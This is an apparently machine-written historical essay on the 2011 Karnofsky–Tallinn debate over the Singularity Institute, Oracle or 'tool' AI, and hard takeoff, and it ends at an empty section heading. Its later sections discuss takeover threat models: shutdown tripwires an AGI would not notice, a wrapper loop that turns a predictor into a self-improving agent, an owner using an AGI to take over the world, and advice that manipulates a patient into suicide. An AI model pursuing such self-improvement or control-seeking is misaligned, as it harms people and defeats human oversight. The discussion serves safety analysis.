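# Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn's 2011 exchange on the Singularity Institute and AI risk

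## The people, the charity and how the conversation came about

In May and June 2011 Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn argued, first by phone and then by email, about whether the Singularity Institute deserved donors' money. The institute was a small American charity that worked on the risk from smarter-than-human artificial intelligence. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of the institute's main supporters. Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the phone call. GiveWell published the call and the emails online that summer as one document, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011).

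Karnofsky already agreed that AI could be catastrophic and had told the institute so in an interview three months earlier. But he doubted whether its research would help, whether it had the right people, and whether AI would work the way the institute expected.

### The institute, GiveWell and the speakers

The charity's full name was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which appears in documents of the time as "SIAI" or "SI". It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In early 2011 Michael Vassar was its president and Eliezer Yudkowsky its best-known researcher. The charity ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, and had a following among readers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, two blogs about reasoning well.

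Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities whose work was proven, cost-effective and ready to expand. The Singularity Institute was a poor fit for those criteria because it was preparing for a machine that nobody yet knew how to build. But GiveWell's audience was growing, with web traffic roughly doubling in 2010 (GiveWell, 2011), and readers kept asking about the institute.

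In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) summarised a longer account of how his views had developed, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. There he gave two likely reasons for looking harder at the institute in 2011: the readers' questions, and the thinking GiveWell had begun in February or March about a programme for ideas that its usual test could not handle. GiveWell announced the programme in September as GiveWell Labs.

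Tallinn had been a programmer for most of his life. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), the interviewer Nathan Labenz recalled first meeting him around 2010, when Tallinn had recently wrapped up his involvement with Skype. By the following winter, Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software startup, were matching donations to the institute up to a total of $125,000, about a quarter of its annual spending. Their *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* ran until 20 January 2011.

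Amodei speaks on the call but wrote none of the emails, and the transcript does not introduce him. By 2013 he was one of Open Philanthropy's science advisers, and that year he went with Karnofsky to a meeting with MIRI about its strategy, according to a later Open Philanthropy report on AI risk.

### The vocabulary

Both men assumed familiarity with a few terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches or beats people at all intellectual tasks. Narrow AI is very capable, but only in one domain, such as chess or route planning. In 2011 every working AI system was narrow, so any claim about AGI concerned something that did not exist.

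Friendly AI was the institute's name for an AGI whose goals its builders have made good for people, and also for the theory of how to build one. Unfriendly AI is an AGI without such goals. It need not be hostile; it is enough that it pursues something else very effectively. The institute counted unfriendly AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its future. (Karnofsky at the time took the phrase to mean extinction.)

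A hard takeoff is a jump to vastly superhuman AI so fast that people have no time to react. On the call, Karnofsky described it as the overnight development of a super-powerful, super-intelligent machine. Tallinn cared more that nobody could correct or reverse it. The idea made early research look urgent, because if there will be no time to fix an AGI's goals after it arrives, somebody has to work out the theory beforehand. The institute also expected the jump to come from a program that rewrites its own source code, and one of its main research questions was how such a program could keep changing itself while keeping the same overall goal.

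An Oracle AI is an AGI that only answers questions. It calculates what would follow from different actions and reports the results, and people decide what to do.

### What Karnofsky thought in 2010

Karnofsky had stated a position a year before the exchange in *Singularity Summit*, a short GiveWell blog post from June 2010. He believed AI carried enormous risks and enormous upsides, and he thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. He did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor, but he was open to changing his mind in either direction and planned to attend the Summit. He wrote that his knowledge of the subject came from the two blogs and from speaking with Vassar.

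Most of the argument is in the comments under the post. Paul Crowley asked how any charity helping people alive today could compete with one that cut existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky accepted the point if taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that people should fund existential-risk charities. He had discussed many proposals for reducing such risks directly and was not convinced that any would have more than a negligible effect. It also bothered him that the arguments for them would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people carrying it out.

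Karnofsky called the trap "Pascal's Mugging", a term that came from the institute's own circle. In the usual story, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that, even multiplied by a tiny probability, it seems worth more than your wallet. Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. But he rejected investing based on a story with no serious empirical grounding, where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low.

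Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Open Philanthropy, disagreed, comparing the case to voting. In some swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and nobody calls voting there a case of Pascal's mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would reduce the risk by one in a billion on average, and Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly do that much. He added that a person who cannot name a probability can often still be confident that it is above some low threshold.

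This is a good reply to someone who only distrusts vague numbers. Karnofsky answered that he could not place the institute's chance of success above any particular threshold, and that anyone sure it was above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion. So they disagreed mainly about how likely the institute was to succeed, which an evaluator can at least try to investigate.

### The February 2011 interview

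In February 2011 Karnofsky met Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and a few others connected with it. Karnofsky wrote notes on the conversation, and Murray and Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, added comments and corrections before GiveWell published them.

The institute was tiny, spending around $500,000 a year by the rough estimates in the notes. Its four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000 each, with Yudkowsky paid the most, and the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Salaries and the programme together came to roughly $406,000 a year, so most of the budget went on people. Over the previous year the institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

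Some of the work was on subjects other than AI. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of confusing areas of research such as nutrition. Others were trying to publish academic papers, or working on decision theory and models of friendliness. Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would produce substantially more activity, and the institute's representatives said they had no immediate plans for the extra money. They were still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project, which might one day cost several million dollars a year.

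That settled, at least for the time being, whether GiveWell should send the institute new donors. Karnofsky still wanted to know what to tell existing donors. He used stock-picking terms, asking whether the institute was a "hold" (they should keep giving) or a "sell" (they should stop).

Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly AI, if somebody could create it first, would be astronomically beneficial. His intuition was that the institute's specific work would not help bring this about. He gave that intuition little weight because he knew little about AI research, and looked instead at the views of people who should know more. The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments, and those he knew personally and thought best placed to judge mostly disagreed with them for the same reasons he did. Many impressive people spoke at the Singularity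 Summit, but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

Karnofsky also could not tell whether the team was any good. He saw little that he considered impressive, meaning something many people had attempted and few had managed. The institute had no patents or commercially viable products, and its publications were in philosophy, whose relevance he doubted. He did not claim that building a Friendly AI required any of these things, but he thought that people with rare insight and ability should be able to use them to achieve things outsiders can recognise, and that trying to do so would hold the institute to some standard besides its own intuitions.

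The institute's side accepted much of this. They were trying to publish in academic journals, partly for this reason. They blamed the thin record on changes of direction. For example, Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare, but dropped it after deciding it was the wrong problem.

The institute disagreed with Karnofsky about patents and products. It wanted Friendly AI to exist before unfriendly AI did, and publishing knowledge that would help anyone build an AGI could work directly against that aim. Karnofsky thought it could sell harmless applications, such as speech recognition or translation software, and that the money and prestige would outweigh the danger. The institute's answer left outsiders very little to check, because a group with valuable secrets would look much the same as a group with none. The answer could still be right, and it may well be what a careful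 group would say, but it gave Karnofsky no reason to raise his estimate of the team.

Some people had told Karnofsky that the project was worthwhile even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He called this a Pascal's Mugging and refused to endorse the project unless it was also credible and had a workable approach. The institute's representatives said they agreed with him and that, although others might make that argument on their behalf, they did not make it themselves.

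The notes were public by 7 May. One commenter on *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, a LessWrong notice, was surprised that nobody had taken up Karnofsky's main point, that the institute looked unimpressive from outside even if you granted all its premises. The commenter thought Murray's reply amounted mostly to "we're working on it". Another commenter defended the lack of a spending plan, arguing that the institute needed money on hand to hire the right people when they appeared and could not scale up the way a health programme can.

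A member of the institute's staff later complained that Karnofsky himself had chosen to meet Murray, who was running a student programme and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs. The staff member also said that no leader of the institute had seen the notes before publication. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar whom to meet, that Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray, and that Vassar and Willey had both sent corrections, which he had included. The staff member thanked him and admitted to not having known any of this.

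So the complaint about procedure fails, but Murray may still have been a poor spokesman. A second member of the institute wrote that Murray's answers did not represent its positions well. His answer about money calls for the most caution. In a January 2012 comment on GiveWell's 2010 post, Karnofsky noted that the institute's representatives had since implied that it could use more funding, though they had shown no interest in explaining how.

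### From the interview to the published exchange

Tallinn's name came up when Karnofsky complained about the lack of endorsements. The institute's representatives named Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest. They said Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good intellectual rebuttal to the institute's ideas, had found no one, and had become a donor. Karnofsky knew about Thiel but not Tallinn. He said a conversation with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind, and by the end of the interview he called it probably his best short-term step.

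The call took place on 10 May 2011. GiveWell published a paraphrased transcript that both men edited, so its wording is not always what they said on the phone. Karnofsky questioned one of Tallinn's edits in the first email, on 12 May. In Karnofsky's own notes, Tallinn had said that it was very important to prevent a hard takeoff if at all possible. Tallinn had changed this to say that all forms of hard takeoff are dangerous and that people need to think about all of them. Karnofsky asked whether the change was deliberate. Tallinn said he had been trying to be more precise, and offered to add a phrase about having no time to react, which does not appear in the published transcript.

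The same email also queried Tallinn's edited answer about Oracle AI, and this became the main subject of their correspondence. Tallinn replied that he had never considered the scenario Karnofsky described, and sent an analysis the next day. By 15 May Karnofsky thought they were learning more about each other's views by email than they had by voice, and suggested carrying on informally and tidying up later. They exchanged 24 emails, twelve each, with the last on 24 June. The emails were published largely as written, including typos and smileys, so they are better evidence than the call of what each man thought at the time.

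Tallinn gave permission to publish on 24 June, and a LessWrong comment of 29 August links to a notice about the document, so GiveWell must have released it between those dates. The notice, *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, quotes the takeaways Karnofsky presented with the document. He had appreciated Tallinn's thoughtfulness but still disagreed with how the institute thought about Friendliness. He attributed their differences more to philosophy and to intuitions about how people would use AI than to computer science. This last point is Karnofsky's own reading of the exchange. It repeats his email of 24 June almost word for word, and Tallinn had replied to that email that he did not think such an analysis would be very valuable.

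Karnofsky's 2016 account, in Open Philanthropy's document, treats something he had linked from a 2011 post to GiveWell's public discussion group as the main record of his early views, rather than the exchange with Tallinn. The account links to the same post again under the words "My 2011 conversation with MIRI". This is most likely the February interview, since Tallinn was a donor and not on the institute's staff. According to the account, Karnofsky already doubted before 2011 that future AI would act on its own instead of serving as a tool, but he did not consider the point important until about the middle of that year. The February notes are consistent with this, since they don't mention the idea. It comes up on the May call, as a question about Oracle AI, and takes up most of the emails.

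## Could the Singularity Institute's research help? The phone call and its sequel

The transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn edited opens with Karnofsky asking whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. No other group had brought the problem to his attention, and the AI developers he talked to did not necessarily know about it. He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them to admit he was right.

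Tallinn also wanted tools such as "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that an AGI would not notice and that would shut it down if it strayed from expected behaviour. He conceded that their value was hard to judge, since nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky said this was exactly his issue. He compared the work to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or even before computers existed. A designer in 1930 might have guessed that people would like to keep up with distant friends, but could hardly have drawn up plans that a web programmer would later want.

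Tallinn replied that he was not treating this as an ordinary technological challenge. He put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more and compared the situation to having a terminal disease. The patient is trying to stay alive, and even if this turns out to be a bad time to look for a cure, doing nothing is much worse.

The comparison explains why Tallinn would accept long odds, but it doesn't show whether this particular treatment could work. Karnofsky then asked whether the institute should build tools at all or just raise awareness. Tallinn could vouch for its work raising awareness and only hoped it could build tools, but he thought tools were clearly more valuable and wanted it to try. He thought the institute had enough money for what it was already doing. With more, he would have it look for ways to scale up the search for answers.

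### How the work could become moot

Karnofsky's main argument rested on a guess that, in any given area of thought, people working with computers would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. In the study of intelligence, this meant researchers would probably have new tools for thinking about AGI before it existed. Those tools would make the institute's work "moot", his word for research that later events or better tools make irrelevant before anyone needs it. The same guess applied to the development of very powerful technologies. Somebody working with a computer might gain control of one, which could also make the work moot.

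Tallinn agreed that this could happen. He still put the probability of a hard takeoff this century in double digits, and suggested that they spend a day or so going through the evidence behind their estimates.

They returned to the subject by email in mid-June. Tallinn asked whether teams equipped with narrow AI might become powerful enough to delay or block AGI, for instance by enabling an all-controlling world government. He thought this had a real chance of happening, though well below 50%. Karnofsky answered that such a team could make the institute's work moot without conquering anything, by studying the same questions and very quickly finding everything the institute had found and far more. He found it hard to imagine somebody building a general, self-improving, autonomous AI before something of this kind had happened.

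He sent a second email the same day, 15 June, to highlight the thought that people who try to develop knowledge that will only be useful very far in the future are probably wasting their time. By then, he argued, someone will probably have a tool, such as a narrow AI, that produces the knowledge much more efficiently. He considered this almost guaranteed if the knowledge is only useful once society can build an AGI.

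Tallinn objected to the talk of guarantees. He wrote that nobody can guarantee that an asteroid won't hit the Earth this afternoon, and that this does not invalidate what the institute is doing. To be confident, Karnofsky needed a very plausible scenario in which such a team appears and supersedes the institute, and he could not just postulate one. Karnofsky thought there were many such scenarios. For example, a "philosopher AI", superhuman at philosophy and incapable of anything else, could quickly make the existing work moot. Or an AI specialised in psychology and social science might show that a theory of Friendliness would have practically no effect on the people who eventually build AGI.

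These examples have very different outcomes. A philosopher AI that worked out how to make an AGI friendly would reduce the danger, while a social-science AI that showed developers would ignore the theory would leave the danger unchanged and only teach donors that one way of reducing it is useless. The examples are also in tension, since developers who would ignore a theory from the institute could just as easily ignore one from a machine. And neither quite meets Tallinn's request, because Karnofsky described what the tools could do but not who would build them or why those people would use them for safety. Tallinn had said in the same exchange that narrow-AI developers were usually unaware of the issue, and that those who did know about it had often learned of it through the institute's influence.

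Tallinn never pressed the point. On 22 June he set aside the role of narrow AI "for now" to concentrate on Karnofsky's idea of an AGI that only gives advice, like Google Maps. Karnofsky still thought it overwhelmingly likely that people and narrow AIs would make the institute's work moot before AGI arrived, so most of the correspondence was about a possibility he considered relatively small.

### Why agreeing on a date did not help

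Tallinn had asked what Karnofsky meant by "very very far in the future." Tallinn gave at least a 10% probability to AGI by 2031, and thought it too risky to wait for people's abilities to improve before an irreversible event of that size. Karnofsky said the estimate didn't sound unreasonable and wasn't a key point of disagreement. By "far" he meant technologically far. Even if AGI came within 20 years, he expected many revolutionary narrow AIs to come first.

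His argument therefore holds even on a short timeline, as long as the inventions arrive in the order he expected and far enough apart. A philosopher AI that appeared ten years before AGI would give researchers time to redo the institute's work properly, but if it appeared only two months before, they might find whatever work had already been done useful. Karnofsky doesn't say in his emails how long he expected the interval to be.

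There is some reason to think it could be short. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was a massive "kluge", or clumsy assembly, of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms. The result would have a very different architecture from a system whose builders had thought about safety from the beginning. If so, the narrow AIs Karnofsky was counting on for help would also be parts of the AGI. Their arrival would mean that AGI was close, and perhaps that its builders had already chosen a design that was hard to make safe.

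The date of AGI's arrival settles little, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2031, and a 90% chance that, if it comes, better tools will have overtaken the institute's work by then. That leaves a 1% chance that AGI arrives while the work is still the best available. Tallinn would presumably consider 1% ample for such a small charity. Karnofsky would want to multiply it by the chance that the work was any good. In 2010 he had said he could not put that chance above any particular threshold.

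### Amodei's objection and the three bombs

On the call, Dario Amodei also worried that Google, Facebook or a similar company might, over the next few years, come up with insights that changed people's view of what intelligent systems are. With so much AI research going on, he wondered whether the institute's work would turn out to be relevant. Tallinn thought such insights were more likely to come from neuroscientists and AGI startups, with Google a possible exception because it was working on AGI. He said the insights could well make the institute's work moot, but there was a real possibility that they wouldn't, and the stakes were very high, as if people were trying to defuse a bomb.

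Amodei doubted the bomb analogy itself. He found the concepts of "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" so vague that he thought the most likely outcome was that they would not apply at all to what happened. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. In Karnofsky's version of the analogy, there is a bomb, nobody present knows anything about bombs, and a bomb squad may or may not be on its way. He thought that when people understand so little, coming up with ideas for the squad doesn't really help, and they should work on other important problems.

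Amodei's version is more troubling for a donor than Karnofsky's, because it implies that the research could do harm, not just waste money and talent. If so, high stakes are no longer a reason to try everything. Ian Turner had raised the same possibility in a comment on GiveWell's 2010 post, asking what would happen if a charity's attempt to reduce existential risk caused the end of life.

Tallinn's reply addressed whether the bomb exists. He said that intelligence had disrupted the planet enormously over the last 100,000 years, and that he could hardly imagine people building systems as far above them as they are above insects without the world changing completely. He didn't accept the good record of past technology as a reason to wait, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that greater intelligence makes a dumb system safer and a smart one more dangerous. He concluded that the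 burden of proof fell on those who said the institute's activities could not be useful, and that people should be doing everything they could.

But Karnofsky already accepted the danger. He doubted that this research would help, and a large danger doesn't make any given response to it useful. Declining to fund the institute also didn't have to mean doing nothing. In the 2010 comments, Karnofsky had argued that everyday good works also improve humanity's chances by adding to its resources and human capital, and that a project aimed directly at existential risk has to do better than that.

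By his last email, on 24 June, Karnofsky had moved close to Amodei's view. He called it "another very strong possibility" that the whole framework was wrong and that these conversations would seem silly in 50 years, for reasons nobody could foresee.

### Counting assumptions

On the call Karnofsky also complained that the case for the institute kept needing further assumptions. There had to be a hard takeoff, and it had to take the form of a computer rewriting its own source code. Tallinn agreed that a hard takeoff could happen in ways the institute's current work did not address. For example, a group of uploaded scientists (human minds running on computers) might use their superhuman abilities to build an AGI very quickly. He concluded that people needed to think about all the forms a hard takeoff could take. This is a good argument for more research on AI risk, but in making it Tallinn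 conceded Karnofsky's point about the research the institute was doing.

Karnofsky saw the limits of this way of arguing. In his last email he wrote that anyone can rephrase a prediction as a long list of conditions that must all be true, and that he and Tallinn were each doing this to the other's scenario. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a LessWrong post from November 2011, quoted the remark. One commenter there agreed that this was a false choice, since the same claim can be written in logic as either a set of joint requirements or a set of alternatives.

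Another commenter thought that weak evidence of a problem was enough to justify studying it, so even a vague idea that somebody might create AGI, and that it might go wrong, would be a reason to set up a research institute. Karnofsky could have accepted this. He agreed when Tallinn asked whether it was worthwhile to study how much power teams with narrow AI could gain, and whether groups like the institute were qualified to do it. But he complained that the institute was instead pursuing a goal that seemed to take the answers for granted.

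### Products and credentials

Karnofsky repeated his February suggestion that the institute should be able to sell harmless innovations along the way. Tallinn said he cared about the final result, and that demanding commercial byproducts was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to also have a use in some other area. He thought selling products was a sensible tactic for an AGI startup, and that the world needed a variety of research teams and tactics.

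This addresses products as a source of income and prestige, but Karnofsky also wanted them as a test of the institute's ability. He had written in 2010 that projects with tangible results in the short or medium term are more accountable and more likely to succeed, because they are tested against reality sooner. The institute's research could be valuable without having other uses, but past successes would still help show whether the institute was able to do it.

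Karnofsky then said he was struggling to evaluate the team. He liked some of its members' writing but saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect. Tallinn, speaking as a lifelong programmer, vouched that they were very intelligent and immersed in the problems that had to be solved before anyone could develop safe AGI. He added that the world needed many more such groups and that he knew of only two to five, depending on how one counted. Tallinn's testimony is worth something, but it is about the people, and he had begun the call by saying that he knew little about their results. The scarcity of groups may be the better argument, since a donor who wanted to fund this kind of work in 2011 had very few places to send the money.

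### What early work can do besides solve the problem

LessWrong readers discussed the "moot" argument in the comments on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*. One did not see how a powerful team would make the institute's work moot, because people who controlled the world could still not know what to do with it, or could make fatal mistakes. This is a fair objection to the scenario in which somebody seizes power, but a weaker one to the philosopher AI. Another reader replied that Karnofsky's point was that the work might become much easier later. A third thought that if a philosophy AI could outdo the institute, then 99% of the institute's value lay in identifying the problem, which it had already done.

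The third reader counted this in Karnofsky's favour. But a group has to keep pointing out a problem. Most of the developers Tallinn met had still not heard of this one, and people can't put a question to a philosopher AI until they know it exists. There were small signs that the institute's ideas were reaching the right people. According to GiveWell's notes of the February interview (GiveWell, 2011), the institute's representatives said that a friend of their community had joined Google's AGI team and that another might follow. They offered this as evidence of outside approval, though it could matter more as a way for concern about safety to reach the people building the machines.

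The philosopher Toby Ord considered the timing of such research in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He largely supported Karnofsky on direct research. He argued that people see distant threats poorly, so early researchers may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, do work that others would have done anyway, or struggle with something that later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He accepted that some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, but he was unsure how many years' head start this justified.

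By contrast, Ord thought that work that brings in people and money or corrects a movement's direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. An hour spent recruiting might yield a hundred hours of work later. He allowed that some technical research is also worth doing early, because it can show whether a risk is credible, earn academic respect and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. On this view, the institute's papers could have been worth funding in 2011 even if a machine would later redo them all. That would depend on whether they attracted capable people, and Karnofsky had complained in February that so few such people had endorsed the institute.

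The institute itself had no settled answer. *So You Want to Save the World* is a list of open problems by Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in late 2011. He asks which problems people must solve themselves and which they could leave to an AI, and whether an AI could do the philosophy of Friendly AI before it took over the world. He also asks whether the next ten years would produce better research if people started at once, or if they spent the first seven raising money and improving how people reason, and then hired more and better researchers.

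## Would a general AI act or only advise? The emails

On the phone, Karnofsky had said he saw no reason people couldn't build an Oracle AI, which only answers questions. Tallinn replied that the process of working out the answers had to be safe too. A powerful enough program might turn the planet into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to produce or check its answer. He thought this especially hard to rule out if the program could rewrite its own source code.

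Karnofsky returned to the subject in the first email of the exchange, on 12 May 2011, by comparing prediction to arithmetic. He argued that once people worked out how to make machines do arithmetic, machines became far better at it than people almost immediately, without having to rewrite themselves. If researchers came to understand prediction equally well, they could program a computer to predict far better than any person. He thought this would be a very fast takeoff, but that the result would still be a kind of calculator.

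### The Google Maps AGI

At first Karnofsky's program had two lines, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. On 15 May he compared it to Google Maps. You enter a destination, get a route and a map to inspect, and change your request if the route looks wrong. The software doesn't drive your car. By 18 May he was calling his idea the "Google Maps AGI", later shortened to GMAGI, and had written out a longer program that works like this:

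- It reads the user's request and turns it into a utility function, a rule that gives higher scores to outcomes the user would prefer. Karnofsky thought this took only a human level of skill at understanding what a speaker wants.
- It goes through a fixed list of all possible actions. For each one, a prediction function works out the outcome from a fixed set of data, larger than any person could process.
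- It scores each predicted outcome and keeps track of the best action so far.
- At the end it reports the best action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and different assumptions.

Only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could do in 2011, and Karnofsky imagined it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware. He saw nothing in the program that could lead it to seize resources, rewrite itself or build another AGI. It might recommend any of these actions, but it had no instruction to carry them out.

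The phrase "tool AI" does not appear in the emails. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea under that name to a July 2011 discussion of the exchange. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) based one of his main objections to the institute on the contrast between tools and agents.

### Three cases and a "master" loop

In his analysis of 13 May, Tallinn divided such systems into three kinds. The first cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do, so it is no more powerful than its makers and there is no takeoff. The second can predict the effects of such changes better than its makers can, and it makes them, growing more powerful each time. The third can find improvements but not make them. Tallinn at first assumed that the third kind would need protective mechanisms to hold it back. Karnofsky saw no need for any in a program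 that only prints predictions, and Tallinn agreed that the system might lack the drive to improve itself.

Tallinn still thought such a system was unstable, because anybody could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step towards some measurable goal and carries out that step. In his example, the program keeps querying the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. The program can be this simple because the predictor supplies all the intelligence. If the program queries it for improvements to the predictor's code and installs them, the system starts improving itself after all.

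Karnofsky mostly accepted this. Asked on 25 May whether adding such a loop would be trivial, he replied "Probably though not definitely". His doubt was that a program that only sends packets might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. He was relying on people not wanting to add the loop, just as he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to let Google Maps drive their car.

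### What the prediction step might hide

Tallinn also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate systems that maximise something from systems that only answer questions. An oracle might in effect be maximising the chance that its answer is true, and almost every AI has parts that maximise something. As a test for designers who believe their oracle is safe, he imagined someone asking it a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The oracle may have a better model of physics than people do, and it has powerful parts working towards an answer. Tallinn asked what guarantees that the work of those parts has no harmful side effects.

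Karnofsky replied only that this sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. But his program suggests a better answer. It uses fixed data and the hardware it already has, so if a question is too hard, it should just answer slowly or incorrectly.

This works if the prediction function is as simple as Karnofsky thought, but Tallinn said on 25 May that this function was what worried him. By 22 June he was calling it "a rug" for sweeping problems under. He argued that because they had defined the GMAGI as fully general, its prediction function had to contain whatever makes a system generally intelligent, along with any dangers that brings. Karnofsky answered that people consider several courses of action without performing any of them, so estimating consequences can't require acting. He pictured a mathematical formula that takes in digital descriptions of an action and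 the data and outputs a prediction.

Karnofsky's answer shows that a harmless predictor is conceivable. But nobody had the formula, so its harmlessness was an assumption. The comparison with people is also limited, because a person with a hard question often runs an experiment or looks for a bigger computer.

### Self-improvement, chess and rival owners

Tallinn thought a system that improved itself was more likely than one that didn't, because developers could use early versions to help build later ones. Programmers already do this with compilers, which translate code into machine instructions.

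Karnofsky answered with the example of chess. Programmers who know the rules can simulate the game and let a program learn by trial and error, so in theory they could build a superhuman player without understanding how to win. But nobody can simulate the entire real world for an AGI to practise in. A program rewriting itself to become more generally intelligent would need some other way to tell a better version from a worse one. Karnofsky thought its makers could provide that only if they understood what general intelligence consists of, in which case they could build the GMAGI directly. He added that even in chess, as he understood the history, people had worked out the right algorithm themselves and run it on superior hardware, rather than having a program teach itself from the rules alone. He believed the same was true of the overwhelming majority of useful superhuman software. Only this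 historical argument would fail if people began building chess programs differently.

He also doubted that an AGI could easily improve on the human method of prediction, which had taken millions of years of trial and error in the real world. Tallinn gave several reasons to think it could. Human thinking is a recent product of evolution, which worked with poor materials and selected for gene survival rather than good reasoning. A non-human mind might also find easy improvements because it has different abilities, such as following extremely long chains of inference. Karnofsky eventually gave a substantial probability to each possibility and called the question a minor point.

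Tallinn asked whether rival groups would feel pressure to make their GMAGI as powerful as possible, to stop it sitting idle while it waited for a person, and to sabotage the others. Karnofsky said they would, but he did not think this was very relevant. He argued that the first reckless owner to switch one on would probably win by having it design superweapons. With a week's head start, that owner would not need to let it rewrite itself. He also thought such an owner would strongly want to avoid an AGI that acted on its own, especially after reading the institute's warnings.

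Karnofsky considered the GMAGI enormously dangerous, mainly because a person could use it to take over the world. He didn't think Friendliness research would help with that, because a greedy or malicious owner would not use the research, and a well-meaning owner who accepted checks and balances would not need it.

Karnofsky wrote that if he were the greedy owner and did try self-modification, he would have the program modify its prediction function, calculate a plan for taking over the world, and repeat until the plan was fast and certain enough to display. He offered this as an example of what a selfish but careful person would do, but nobody checks the modifications in this loop. It is the self-improving system Tallinn described, except that it displays a plan at the end. The week's head start is a guess. If two rivals were a day apart, the pressure Tallinn described would matter a great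 deal.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, examined the same program a year later. The program loops over all possible actions, which no real planner can do. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and the faster search methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. The plan a general system finds would therefore depend partly on what the user wants and partly on which plans its algorithm can easily generate.

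Yudkowsky also doubted that running the human method on faster hardware would be enough. By his account, computer scientists took about 30 years to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. They did it through original research and by writing programs that work quite differently from a human brain. A system that planned better than humanity would have to be able to do the same. This makes it harder to treat writing code as an optional feature that the owner can leave off.

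He counted four parts that Karnofsky had left unexplained: how the system understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it picks a plan without trying every one, and how it explains the plan. The explanation might be impossible to check. A chess computer's full explanation for recommending a move, for example, is a tree of billions of positions. If the system recommends a DNA sequence to produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

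Designers might then tell the system to prefer plans that people can understand, but this causes new problems. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

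Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, argued that writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem. The best plan will probably be a long series of commands to type and emails to send, so its readers will have to trust the system's account of what the plan would lead to. Armstrong also thought the system would favour plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late, because a plan abandoned halfway doesn't achieve its goal.

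One commenter replied that a tool could rank plans by what would happen if somebody carried them out, ignoring the effect of showing them to people. Karnofsky's program seems to work this way, since it scores actions but not its own report. But such a tool could give its top rank to a plan that people would never finish. Designers who wanted usable advice would be tempted to have it predict how people will react, which brings back Armstrong's problem.

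Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's 22 June claim that pretty much all software so far had worked by making suggestions to people. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overestimate how much software gives advice because that is the software they notice. He added that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in another Google Maps.

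This refutes the claim about software in general. But Karnofsky had also said that people let software act only once they are very confident it is safe, and memory allocation fits that description well enough. High-frequency trading is harder to reconcile with his view, because mistakes are expensive and waiting for a person's approval would defeat the purpose.

### Would Friendly AI skills still be useful?

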